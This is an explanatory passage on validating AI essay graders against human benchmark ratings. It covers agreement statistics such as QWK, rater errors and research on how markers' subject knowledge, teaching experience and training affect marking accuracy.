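# Amateur and expert raters as benchmarks for AI grading: how rater qualifications affect validity

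## Human ratings as the standard for an AI grader

An AI grader, which many studies call an LLM judge, is a language model that scores or ranks work such as school essays, exam scripts or the answers of other language models. Human marking is slow and expensive, so schools, testing companies and AI developers have reasons to automate some of it. Before they do, they usually compare the AI grader's scores with benchmark ratings, which are scores that people have given to the same work. This comparison is often the only available evidence that automated scores mean what they should, according to *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a manual from the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS).

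Suppose three markers score the same school essay on a scale from 1 to 6. A crowd worker, who does small paid tasks through an online platform, gives it a 5. An examiner trained on the scoring guide gives it a 3 because the argument contradicts itself halfway through. The AI grader gives it a 5. If the AI grader kept matching the crowd worker over hundreds of essays, that would show it marks much like an untrained reader, which is of limited use to an exam board. Matching the examiner would be more useful, provided the examiner had applied the guide correctly, which needs separate evidence.

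An AI grader's published agreement rate can vary widely depending on how agreement with experts is defined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI graders for medical text, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of the experts 51% of the time.

### From a marked sample to a general claim

Validation studies follow much the same steps whatever the subject. Researchers choose a sample of work and recruit people to rate it, usually with a written scoring guide (a rubric). If several people rate the same piece, the researchers combine their ratings into one. They then run the AI grader on the sample and compute how closely its scores match the human ratings. If the match is close enough, they conclude that the AI grader can replace human raters on work that nobody has rated.

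*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared AI graders with five experts who labelled a sample of the same items. On one five-level score, the AI grader matched the experts' merged label for 66.7% of the items. Its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), an agreement statistic that reaches 1 for a perfect match, was .84. QWK between pairs of experts ranged from .74 to .90. Because the AI grader fell within that range, the researchers concluded that the result supports its use at scale. This conclusion assumes that later work resembles the sample. It also assumes that the five experts were measuring the right thing, which no agreement statistic can establish.

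*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses a similar standard. It counts an AI grader as human-like if its average agreement with people is within one standard deviation of people's average agreement with each other. In such a study, people provide the reference answers, and how much they disagree determines how closely the grader must match them.

Benchmark ratings matter more for language models than for older scoring software. Engineers built the older systems to predict human ratings from chosen features of writing, as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues explain in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024). A language model that simply receives a scoring guide in its prompt has no explicit connection to human ratings, and its users cannot easily find out how it arrived at a score. Casabianca and colleagues therefore want more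 evidence for such systems, including checks that scores stay consistent over time. ETS warns that, for automated scoring in general, the case for the scores can often be no stronger than the case for the human ratings behind them.

### Agreement about the wrong thing

In educational testing, the construct is the quality that a test's designers want a score to measure, such as writing ability or the clinical safety of a piece of advice. Reliability is how closely ratings would match if repeated by similar raters or on another occasion. Validity is how well the evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. Shepard (2016) describes a similar definition, from the joint standards of three American professional bodies, as the field's consensus. This definition ties validity to a particular use, so the same scores may be good enough for feedback in class but not for deciding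 who graduates.

Reliability has a formula. Classical test theory, which Uto (2026) applies to essay marking in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each mark $X$ as a true score $T$ plus a random error $\varepsilon$:

$$X = T + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores across essays and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the errors. If $\sigma_T^2$ is 3 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 1, a single rater's marks have a reliability of .75. Uto describes the true score as the mark one would expect on average over a population of raters, so despite its name, it can depend on who the raters are. Crowd workers and trained examiners are different populations, and the formula does not require their average marks to be equal.

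Suppose three pupils each write an essay on the causes of the First World War, and the grades are meant to measure historical reasoning. Essay A is fluent but gets the order of events wrong, Essay B is middling in every way, and Essay C is clumsy but well argued. Two raters who know little history judge the essays by their prose and agree perfectly, giving A, B and C scores of 5, 3 and 2. A historian gives them 2, 3 and 5. An AI grader that rewards fluent prose would match both amateur raters on every essay, and a study that used the amateurs' scores as its benchmark would report complete success.

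Adding more raters of the same kind would not expose an error they all make because, as ETS points out, a shared error produces no difference between their scores. A high correlation with good human ratings does not prove that an AI grader measures what the raters measure. Two sets of scores can rise and fall together without measuring the same thing, as pupils' reading and mathematics scores often do.

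AI graders can also agree with one another for poor reasons. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 AI graders with human raters on tasks in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the AI graders agreed with one another about as much as the human raters did, but their agreement with the human raters was only 58–66% of the level among humans. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion that had a checkable answer.

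### What makes a rater qualified

In this literature, "expert" and "qualified" can refer to four different things: knowledge of the subject, experience of judging such work, training on the scoring guide, and a pass in an accuracy test. Exam organisations handle several of these at different stages. ETS advises test providers to recruit people with suitable education, subject knowledge or teaching experience, train them on the guide, and require them to pass a qualifying test before they mark anything that counts. In that test, they score responses whose marks a panel of experienced raters has already agreed. Those who fail may get a second attempt or more training, or have to leave the session.

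One person can have some of these qualifications and lack the others. A history professor with thirty years of research experience may never have opened the scoring guide for a school exam. She might take marks off for ignoring recent scholarship, which the guide does not require of sixteen-year-olds. A recent chemistry graduate who knows little history may still pass the marking test after carefully studying the guide and sample essays. ETS describes an invented social studies exam whose raters need a college degree, but not necessarily in the subject. The training materials supply the content they lack, partly because even specialists may not know all of a broad subject. A rater who knows American history, for example, may not know economics.

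Here, an expert rater has professional knowledge of the subject or long experience of judging such work, and an amateur rater has neither. That makes the professor an expert and the graduate an amateur, although only the graduate has shown any accuracy with this guide. The statement "experts rated the answers" therefore doesn't establish whether the raters were trained or tested. Researchers have run separate experiments on how much training improves an amateur's marking.

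The gap between amateur and expert raters matters in AI work because of how developers find their raters. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) contrasts AI developers with large testing companies, which keep big pools of trained raters, many of them career raters. AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing sites, or through firms that take on subject specialists for temporary projects. Their pools may be smaller, and the raters less trained and less motivated, so a few unusual raters can shift the results.

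An AI grader can agree much more with one human rater than with another who has the same qualifications. *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) compares ten AI graders with two certified raters of the AP Chinese exam, an American test for advanced school students, who marked the same work. On one email-writing task with 30 responses, ChatGPT 4o had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement, of .74 with one rater and .48 with the other. The two raters had a QWK of .68 with each other. The size of the gap between .74 and .48 deserves some caution because the sample is small and the rater with whom ChatGPT 4o agreed more had also prepared the AI graders with examples and guidance.

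### How raters err

Severity is a rater's steady tendency to give lower marks than others for the same work; leniency is the opposite. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish looked for these tendencies in ratings that 15 trained people had given to summaries of news articles, on scales from 1 to 7. Three raters were consistently lenient and another three were mostly severe, but only relative to the other raters. Most of the group gave a great many 7s, and the three severe raters did not. The summaries may have been excellent and those three too harsh, or the majority may have been unable to tell the levels of the scale apart, in which case the "severe" raters were the discerning ones. We cannot tell which is true from the ratings alone.

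Some raters keep their marks near the middle, for instance by using only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. Researchers call this centrality. It does the most harm at the ends of the scale, where the best work loses marks and the worst gains them. One of the severe raters of the news summaries also showed this pattern, so the same rater can have more than one fault.

Halo arises when a rater gives separate marks for qualities such as grammar, structure and use of evidence, but one general impression influences them all. It is hard to detect because good writers tend to be good at several things at once, so analysts have to look for sub-scores that correlate more strongly than differences in ability would explain. AI graders can have the same fault. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that asking an AI grader for each sub-score in a separate request halved the halo.

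A tired or careless rater may give the same essay a 4 in the morning and a 3 after lunch. This inconsistency is the random error $\varepsilon$ in the reliability formula. It makes the benchmark less precise without biasing it, whereas severity and halo effects bias the benchmark and may still leave the ratings looking consistent. Statistical methods can correct for some of these errors if the study recorded which rater gave each mark.

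### Three measures on the same ten essays

Exact agreement is the share of pieces on which the AI grader and the benchmark give the same mark. Correlation ($r$) measures how closely two sets of marks follow a rising or falling straight line, and it ignores any constant difference between them. QWK gives partial credit for near misses and corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The three measures can differ greatly on the same data. In this invented example, the AI grader puts the essays in nearly the right order but usually marks them one point too low on a scale from 1 to 6.

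| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rating | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AI grader | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The marks coincide only on essay 2, so exact agreement is 1 in 10, or 10%.

For the correlation, subtract each marker's own average (4.0 for the benchmark, 3.1 for the AI grader) from every mark, multiply the two results for each essay, and take the mean of the products. This gives a covariance of 1.8. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 1.41 and 1.30, gives

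$$r = \frac{1.8}{1.41 \times 1.30} \approx .98$$

QWK starts from the general formula for kappa, which Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena set out in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, together with a rule for partial credit:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad w_{ij} = 1 - \left(\frac{i-j}{n-1}\right)^2$$

The credit $w_{ij}$ depends on the two marks $i$ and $j$ and on the number of points on the scale, $n$. With six points, identical marks earn 1, a gap of one mark earns .96, a gap of two earns .84, and the largest possible gap earns nothing. $P_o$ is the average credit that the real pairs earn. One essay earns 1 and nine earn .96, so $P_o$ is .964. $P_e$ is the credit to expect by chance, which one finds by pairing every benchmark mark with every AI mark, 100 pairs in all, and averaging. Here it is .82. Then

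$$\text{QWK} = \frac{.964 - .82}{1 - .82} = .80$$

Kappa without partial credit comes to −.10 on the same marks, slightly worse than chance.

Uto gives a formula showing that QWK is close to the correlation multiplied by a factor that shrinks when the two sets of marks differ in average or spread. In the example, that factor is about .82. Adding one point to each of the AI grader's marks leaves the correlation at .98 but raises exact agreement to 90% and QWK to .97.

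Doewes and colleagues cite a common rule that an automated scorer is acceptable if its QWK with human marks is at least .70. The AI grader in the table meets this threshold, even though its marks differ from the benchmark on nine out of ten essays. With a pass mark of 4, six pupils pass on the benchmark marks but only four on the AI grader's. Whether the other two should have passed depends on who gave the benchmark marks in the top row. If they came from lenient amateurs, the AI grader's marks may be closer to what a trained examiner would have given.

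QWK also changes with the scale. When two raters swap the marks 1 and 2 and agree on a third essay, Doewes and colleagues report a QWK of .50 if the third mark is a 3 and .78 if it is a 4. QWK can also be low when exact agreement is high. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that pairs of raters gave identical marks for the factual accuracy of the news summaries 68.5% of the time, but QWK was only .50 because marks clustered at the top of the scale and chance alone would have produced many matches. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) shows that QWK can also mislead when the sample size or the balance of marks changes, and recommends other statistics.

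Real AI graders differ enough in severity for the choice of measure to matter. Sunkavalli ran 12 AI graders on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which is marked from 0 to 1000. Their correlations with the human marks all fell between .47 and .56, yet the harshest grader's marks averaged 219 points lower than the most generous grader's on the same essays. The human marks came from essay-correction websites, and the published data do not identify the markers. This does not affect the 219-point difference, which compares the AI graders only with each other, but any claim that a particular AI grader is too harsh depends on the judgement of those unidentified markers.

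## How markers with different backgrounds perform, and what training changes

Exam boards in England have traditionally recruited teachers as markers. AQA, for example, asked for a relevant degree or its equivalent and at least three terms of teaching. Meadows (2006) reviewed the research on such criteria in *Can we predict who will be a reliable marker?* and concluded that it did not support them. By then the boards were short of markers and had a practical reason to find out who else could mark. Researchers gave identical scripts to people with different backgrounds, usually trained them all the same way, and compared their marks with a senior examiner's. Most of these experiments are British and many are small, but the better ones separate the effects of subject knowledge, teaching experience and marking experience.

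### From an answer to a mark

In *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, Suto and Greatorex (2006) asked 12 experienced examiners to think aloud while they marked GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England and Wales take at 16. Six marked mathematics and six business studies. From the transcripts, Suto and Greatorex identified five marking strategies, which examiners often combine.

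The simplest strategy is matching, in which the examiner compares a word, letter or number in a fixed place with the answer in the mark scheme (the British boards' term for the scoring guide). One mathematics examiner saw 61.49 where the scheme had £69.70 and gave no marks. In scanning, the examiner searches the whole answer space for a detail. A glance is enough to find a name or a number, but a step in a calculation takes some reading. In a third strategy, "no response", the examiner checks that a space that looks blank really is blank.

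Subject knowledge and experience matter most in the other two strategies, evaluating and scrutinising. When evaluating, an examiner decides whether what the pupil has written is true or makes sense. The examiner can draw on the mark scheme, their own knowledge of the subject, teaching experience, earlier marking, and advice from senior examiners. Examiners scrutinise unexpected answers, trying to reconstruct the pupil's reasoning and decide whether it deserves credit. One pupil had named a company's finance director as a decision-maker. The examiner paused, then accepted the answer because finance directors sometimes have a key influence on decisions. Someone who knew nothing about how companies work would have had little basis for that judgement.

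A marker who lacks the necessary knowledge may look for expected terms in an answer instead of evaluating it. Tes' *Poor report untrained markers* describes a critical report on the marking of a national English test for 14-year-olds. One pupil wrote that Romeo uses "Simples and Metfords", presumably meaning similes and metaphors, and the marker ticked it. According to the report, markers regularly ticked technical terms that pupils did not seem to understand.

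Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009), in *Thinking about making the right mark*, cite evidence that graduates who had never taught or marked used the same five marking strategies as experienced examiners. Suto and Greatorex suggest that some judgements begin as slow, deliberate applications of a rule and become quick and intuitive with practice. Several of the examiners they interviewed worried that some colleagues made this change on certain questions before they were ready. Their study covered only two exams, and thinking aloud may have altered how the examiners worked.

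### Training, from the mark scheme to live checks

Suto and colleagues describe the traditional procedure for GCSEs and A-levels (the exams at 18). A new examiner first takes a course on marking in the subject. The principal examiner, the most senior marker for the paper, marks some scripts before anyone else does, to serve as benchmarks. The other examiners mark a small practice batch and then usually attend a standardisation meeting, where the principal examiner takes them through the mark scheme. They mark some scripts under close supervision and discuss difficult answers with one another.

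The next step serves as a certification test. Each examiner submits a sample of marked scripts, and a senior examiner checks it and sends back written comments. If the marking is not accurate enough, the examiner has to submit another sample. Examiners may not mark their full allocation until the senior examiner is satisfied.

Checks continue during live marking. Benton (2019), in *Which is better: one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers?*, describes how boards place scripts that senior examiners have already marked at random intervals among each marker's work. The markers cannot tell which scripts these are. CERP's *Quality of marking* (2019), a publication from AQA's research centre, gives the standard tolerances for such checks:

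| Marks available for the question | Largest acceptable difference from the senior examiners' mark |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0 |
| 4–7 | 1 |
| 8–12 | 2 |
| 13–20 | 3 |
| 21–30 | 4 |
| 31 or more | 5 |

If the senior examiners gave an answer 11 out of 18, any mark from 8 to 14 passes. Boards use these limits to monitor people who are already marking, not as an entry test, but the limits still show how close a mark must be to count as accurate. A severe marker who gave every 18-mark answer three marks too few would pass every check, and only analysing the checks together would reveal the pattern.

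Monitoring also needs enough check scripts. CERP looked at ten markers on six questions. In 12 of the 60 marker-question combinations, the marker had seen too few check scripts for the board to be 80% sure of detecting an inconsistent marker.

### Four groups of markers and the same 98 papers

In *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird tested the traditional recruitment rule. They recruited 57 people with English degrees: 17 graduates with no teaching experience, 16 trainee teachers, 15 teachers with at least three years' experience who had never marked for an exam board, and 9 experienced markers. All marked the same papers from the 2003 national English test for 14-year-olds. The researchers had drawn 100 papers at random from 36,810, keeping the mix of school types, and dropped two that had printed badly.

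The training closely followed the real procedure. Everyone attended two days of training, marked practice papers, and sent them to a supervisor for comments. They then marked a first batch of 22 pupils' papers and received the chief marker's marks and comments on ten of them.

The test had 13 short reading questions, a longer 30-mark writing task, and two tasks connected with Shakespeare, one in reading (18 marks) and one in writing (20 marks). The researchers compared each person's marks with the chief marker's by calculating the correlation, the share of pupils who received the same national curriculum level, and the average size of the difference in marks.

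| | English graduates | Trainee teachers | Teachers | Experienced markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of markers | 17 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| Mean correlation, whole test | .89 | .91 | .92 | .92 |
| Mean correlation, Shakespeare reading | .78 | .81 | .85 | .86 |
| Mean correlation, Shakespeare writing | .74 | .77 | .79 | .80 |
| Same level as chief marker, whole test | 58.7% | 61.5% | 62.7% | 58.9% |
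| Average difference, out of 100 marks | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

On the ordinary reading and writing components, the groups' correlations did not differ significantly. On the Shakespeare reading task, the graduates and the trainees both did significantly worse than the experienced markers, while on the Shakespeare writing task only the graduates did. The teachers, who had never marked for a board, did about as well as the experienced markers throughout. This suggests that teaching experience helped more than marking experience.

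Royal-Dawson and Baird think the Shakespeare tasks may have required a sense of what pupils of that age had been taught and could be expected to write. A degree in English does not provide that. Every marker in the study had an English degree, so the results do not show how people with no subject knowledge would mark.

The two groups also overlapped considerably, which the averages don't show. On the Shakespeare reading task, individual graduates' correlations with the chief marker ranged from .65 to .90, and experienced markers' from .82 to .89. The best graduate did slightly better than any experienced marker, and the weakest did far worse. The experienced group may have had no weak members partly because the researchers had recruited only people who had already marked the test to an acceptable standard. Nobody had screened the graduates this way.

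The graduates were slightly worse at putting pupils in the right order, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they awarded the chief marker's level or in how far their marks were from the chief marker's. The experienced markers' marks were 6.9 away on average, and the graduates' were 7.0 away. In every group, about 40% of pupils received a different level from the one the chief marker gave them.

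### When one examiner's marks count as the truth

All these figures are based on the assumption that the chief marker's marks are correct. Royal-Dawson and Baird chose him because he had more experience of marking that year's test than any other senior examiner. They note that, by the exam's rules, nobody could mark more accurately. If he was unusually strict about spelling, a graduate who took a more typical view would appear less accurate. The study had no second chief marker whose marks could have revealed such habits.

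Benton tested the assumption behind this arrangement on 724 exam papers from 2015 to 2018. Each paper had check scripts with a mark from the principal examiner, sometimes agreed with senior colleagues, and marks from at least five ordinary examiners. Benton compared how well the principal examiner's mark and the average of the ordinary examiners' marks predicted the same candidates' results in their other exams.

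The average mark had slightly higher correlations than the principal examiner's mark. In science and mathematics the mean correlations were almost equal, at .793 for the average and .788 for the principal examiner. In the remaining subjects apart from modern languages, a group that includes the humanities, they were .771 and .744. Benton considers it more likely that the average is the more accurate mark than that ordinary examiners respond more to signs of general ability, which would also show up in a candidate's other results. The result concerns groups of trained examiners and does not show that any one of them marks better than the principal examiner.

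When a marker or an AI grader disagrees with a single senior examiner on an essay, some of the disagreement may be due to the senior examiner's error.

### Markers from outside the subject

A much larger experiment included people with no background in the subject. For *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, Meadows and Billington (2010) had 359 people mark 199 part-scripts from GCSE English: 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 English undergraduates and 82 undergraduates in other subjects. Overall, the four groups were equally accurate. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers. Some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

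Consistency matters even when overall accuracy is the same. If one marker gives every essay two marks too few, the exam board can correct the error by adding two marks to each. If another gives half the essays two marks too few and the other half two too many, no adjustment will help, because nobody knows which essays were marked too low and which too high. Meadows reports that British boards routinely adjust the marks of steadily severe or lenient examiners, and considers inconsistency the greater threat for this reason.

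Meadows and Billington also found that some questions were harder for particular groups to mark reliably, but they could not predict which ones from surface features such as the number of marks available. A board therefore cannot ensure reliable marking just by giving the short questions to students and the long ones to teachers.

A smaller study of biology marking also included people who had not been to university. Suto and Nádas presented early results in *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (2008) and published the work with Bell as a journal article in 2011. Five groups of seven to nine people marked 50 answers to each of 23 questions from an international GCSE paper. They had first marked five practice answers to each question and then ten more as a test. Anyone who missed an agreed level of accuracy had to mark another ten.

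Experienced examiners gave exactly the same mark as the principal examiner 94% of the time. The figure was 92% for biology teachers who had never marked for an exam board, 89% for biology graduates, 88% for graduates in other subjects and 87% for non-graduates. At first sight, agreement rises steadily but only modestly with knowledge and experience.

The overall averages understate the gap on difficult questions. Thirteen of the 23 questions needed only matching or simple scanning, and all the groups marked them almost perfectly, so the seven-point gap between examiners and non-graduates must come almost entirely from the other ten. The gap on those ten alone would be about 16 points ($7 \times 23 / 10$). Non-graduates would therefore compare much less favourably with examiners on an exam made up entirely of such questions.

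Suto and Nádas modelled which characteristics best predicted accuracy on the ten harder questions. The best predictor was a marker's highest level of education in any subject, followed by education in a relevant subject, teaching experience and marking experience. They suggest that accurate marking depends largely on reading a mark scheme as its writer meant it, which is a general academic skill. However, the people with marking experience also tended to be better educated, so the study could not fully separate the effects of education and marking experience. Because each group was so small, the exact ranking deserves less weight than the finding that all the groups did well on the simple questions.

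### What training changes

Comparisons made only after training cannot show how much it helped, so Suto and colleagues compared marks from before and after a standardisation meeting. In mathematics and in physics, six expert examiners and six graduates marked 15 answers to each question, attended a meeting of five to six hours led by the principal examiner, and then marked another 50 answers. The experts had taught the subject and marked it professionally, while the graduates had a relevant degree but had done neither.

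Most of the difference between the graduates and the experts disappeared within a day. The graduates gained most on questions that called for more complex strategies, such as evaluating and scrutinising. On these questions, the physics graduates' exact agreement with the principal examiner rose from 67% to 77%, while the experts' rose from 76% to 79%. In mathematics, the graduates' agreement rose from 79% to 87%, while the experts' fell from 88% to 87%.

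The study had no group that marked both batches without attending a meeting, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. An earlier experiment by Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer (1992), which Meadows summarises, did include untrained markers. It compared experienced teachers of English as a foreign language with lay native speakers of English, and half of each group received training. All four groups reached fairly high agreement, but the trained raters agreed more than the untrained ones. Whether raters were teachers made no significant difference to agreement.

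Weigle studied novice and experienced raters of essays by people learning English in the United States. Before training, the novices were more severe, although this depended on the essay title. This difference disappeared after training. Greatorex, Baird and Bell (2002), in *Tools for the trade*, report that Weigle also found training could make individual markers more consistent with themselves. They contrast this with a 1997 study by Lunz and O'Neill, in which retraining did not change examiners' severity. Perhaps beginners adjust more easily than people with settled habits. Consistent with this, Suto and colleagues cite a New Zealand study in which inexperienced examiners were more likely than experienced ones to change how they marked after individual feedback.

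The design of the scoring guide can also narrow the gap. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 2011 study by Barkaoui in which novice and experienced raters were closer in severity when they marked each quality separately than when they gave a single overall mark. The form of training seems to matter less. In a second study by Suto and colleagues, 29 experienced biology examiners received different combinations of meetings, personal feedback and written notes from a senior examiner. Average exact agreement rose from 74% to between 77% and 80%, and no combination was significantly better than another. The effect varied more between questions, and on one question accuracy stayed the same or fell.

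### Training or selection?

Powers and Kubota (1998) studied essays by applicants to American business schools. According to Meadows, the experienced markers had scored essays for ETS before, had graduate degrees and had taught university courses in writing or critical thinking. The inexperienced markers had a first degree, but they had never scored essays in this way and lacked either the graduate degree or the teaching experience. They improved significantly with training, but several had been as accurate as the experienced markers before training.

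Powers and Kubota concluded that the usual entry requirements would exclude people who could mark accurately. A second study, with a different kind of essay, gave similar results, with some evidence that people who scored higher on logical reasoning also marked more accurately. The two groups differed in both teaching experience and education, so neither study can show which of these the experienced markers didn't need.

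Some beginners were already good markers, which complicates the strongest evidence for very short training. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment*, Attali (2016) gave people with little or no rating experience 20 essays to score and told them the correct score immediately after each one. These essays also served as a certification test. Fourteen trainees who passed then scored further essays, and Attali compared their scores with those of 16 raters who had extensive experience of the task. The two groups' scores had similar averages, spread and reliability, and were about equally related to other measures of the writers' ability.

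Attali compared only trainees who had passed, so what the result means depends on how many failed. If 14 out of 16 trainees had passed, it would suggest that almost anyone can learn this task in 20 essays. If 14 out of 100 had, it would mainly suggest that a good test can find the few people who already have the skill. Either finding would be useful to an exam board, but in the second case, an AI project that gave everyone the same 20 essays and kept every trainee would not get a group of raters equal to the experts.

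Some boards already rely on selection. According to Royal-Dawson and Baird, applicants to mark Australia's Queensland Core Skills test did not have to show subject knowledge, but they needed experience of this kind of assessment and had to do well on recruitment tasks. Results from the mathematics and physics study in Cambridge Assessment's *Research Matters* (2007) suggest that screening applicants with simple questions might be enough in some subjects. Physics markers who were more accurate on simple questions were also more accurate on complex ones, but this pattern did not appear in mathematics.

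Asking markers how good they are would be a poor way to judge their accuracy. In mathematics, the experts were more confident than the graduates, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy in both groups. Among the physics graduates, the more confident markers were less accurate.

### Why years of service can mislead

Pinot de Moira (2003) examined the records of AQA examiners in seven subjects and found that years of marking experience was the only personal characteristic that helped to explain their reliability. Examiners may improve with practice, but boards also invite reliable markers back and drop poor ones. Royal-Dawson and Baird, as well as CERP, warn that this selection makes the two explanations hard to separate.

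An invented example shows how strong the effect of selection can be. A board hires 100 new markers, 50 accurate and 50 inaccurate, and none of them ever improves. Each year the board keeps all the accurate markers and drops 40% of the inaccurate ones. After three years, 50 accurate and about 11 inaccurate markers remain, so the share of accurate markers has risen from 50% to 82%. A study that compared these veterans with a new intake would find a large advantage for experience.

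People can also mark for years without finding out what they get wrong. In the traditional GCSE procedure, examiners received comments on their early samples. Senior examiners checked their marking again later in the session but did not pass on the results, according to *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners in tackling the size of marking errors?*. An examiner who misread one line of the mark scheme could repeat the mistake on hundreds of scripts. On-screen marking has made quicker correction possible, and Benton notes that examiners may now receive feedback on their check scripts.

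A rater's length of service is therefore informative mainly when we know whether their marking was checked during that time. Ten years with regular accuracy checks and feedback is much more informative than ten years in which nobody looked at the marks. The same applies to a crowd worker who has completed thousands of rating tasks.

### Matching markers to tasks

People without subject knowledge can mark questions whose acceptable answers can be listed, if they have been trained and checked for accuracy. Royal-Dawson and Baird cite trials in which non-specialists successfully marked selected chemistry questions and a French listening paper. CERP reports that exam boards have since begun to recruit general markers for such work. *Review of literature on item level marking research* (2014), from England's exam regulator Ofqual, describes the resulting division of labour, in which the most complex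 questions go to the most experienced markers.

When a mark scheme cannot list every good answer, markers need to understand the subject or at least be good at following instructions. Graduates with a few days' training often mark such questions about as well as experienced examiners in mathematics, physics and much of English. Individuals differ so much that an accuracy test is a better guide to whom to employ than a job title. Knowledge may carry over between closely related subjects. Pointer, in *Who should mark our science exams?*, found that GCSE science markers seemed equally well suited to biology, chemistry and physics.

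The case for teachers is strongest for long answers that depend on what pupils have studied in class, as the Shakespeare tasks did. CERP describes a study of A-level-style literature essays worth 40 marks, in which examiners who taught a wider range of texts were closer to the senior examiner's marks. Each additional text reduced the average difference by 0.27 marks. Whether the examiner taught the text that the pupil had written about made no difference. CERP suggests that teaching many texts may help examiners recognise skills that apply to all of them, whereas those who teach only a few may look for their favourite interpretations.

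These boundaries are rough. Royal-Dawson and Baird admit that it may be impossible to tell how much a question depends on the curriculum until different kinds of people have marked it. For a new kind of task, such as rating a language model's answers, the safest course is to run the same trial, in which amateurs and experts get the same training and the same work, and see where their ratings differ.

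When markers with different backgrounds disagree, accuracy may not be the only issue. Brown (1995), as summarised by Meadows, compared teachers of Japanese with tourism workers as assessors of a spoken Japanese test for Australian tour guides. The two groups were about equally severe overall, but the teachers were harsher on grammar, vocabulary and fluency, and the tourism workers were harsher on pronunciation. More training could bring the two groups' marks together, but someone would first have to decide how much each of these skills matters in a tour guide.

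## What pooling many amateur judgements can and cannot do

Instead of training or screening amateurs, researchers can hire more of them and average their ratings. Sometimes this works very well. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, describe a NASA project in which amateur astronomers looked for craters in photographs of Mars. The average of their proposed coordinates matched expert scientists' findings. A crater has a definite position, and if one person places it slightly too far left, another will probably place it slightly too far right. Pooling helps with essays and poems only to the extent that the raters' errors also cancel out.

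### How averaging reduces random error

The reliability formula introduced earlier treats each mark as a true score plus a random error. If $k$ raters mark the same essays and their errors are independent, the error variance of the average mark falls from $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/k$, while the variance of the true scores stays the same. Putting this into the reliability formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula, in which $\rho$ is the reliability of one rater and $R_k$ is the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

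$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

A single rater with a reliability of .25 is of little use, since three quarters of the variance in that rater's marks is noise. Twelve such raters together reach a respectable level:

$$R_{12} = \frac{12 \times .25}{1 + 11 \times .25} = \frac{3}{3.75} = .80$$

The first few raters help most. Three raters reach .50 and twelve reach .80, but it takes 27 to reach .90 and 57 to reach .95.

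The formula assumes that the raters work separately. If they can see one another's marks, they may copy one another's mistakes, and twelve raters may then be worth far fewer than twelve independent ones. It also matters whether everyone rates the same pieces. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, Hass, Rivera and Silvia (2018) had three crowd workers rate people's answers to questions such as what would happen if humans no longer needed sleep. Differences in the raters' severity accounted for 57% of the variance in the ratings for this type of question. That figure is rough with so few raters, but their severity clearly differed a great deal. These differences don't affect the rank order if all three raters rate every answer, but if each answer goes to a different trio, some people will do badly just because they drew severe raters.

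### What averaging leaves in

Raters can also share a preference that has nothing to do with the quality they are supposed to judge. To allow for this, we can add a term $B$ to the formula for one rater's mark:

$$X = T + B + \varepsilon$$

Averaging many raters' scores shrinks the random errors that differ from rater to rater, but it does not remove a bias they all share. If the scores are meant to measure how well an essay argues its case, and every rater in the pool gives the same extra credit for fluent prose, the average includes all of that extra credit.

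In an invented example, $T$ has a variance of 1, $B$ a variance of 2 and $\varepsilon$ a variance of 9, and the three are unrelated. One rater's reliability is again .25, because the calculation counts both $T$ and $B$ as consistent ($3/12$), and twelve raters again reach .80. Their correlation with the quality of the argument is less impressive:

| Number of raters | Reliability | Correlation with quality of argument |
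|---|---|---|
| 1 | .25 | .29 |
| 12 | .80 | .52 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .58 |

However many raters we add, the correlation never rises above .58.

A 2001 study by Hickey, summarised by Kaufman and Baer, seems to show a limit of pooling. Children in the second and seventh grades rated the creativity of other children's musical compositions, and the two age groups agreed with each other. Music theorists and three kinds of music teacher also agreed among themselves, but their ratings did not correlate with the children's. Adding a hundred children would have given a steadier average of what children like, but it probably would not have brought that average closer to the adults' ratings. Hickey also recruited three composers, who disagreed so much with one another that their ratings were unusable, so professional status did not guarantee agreement either.

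### From choices between pairs to a scale

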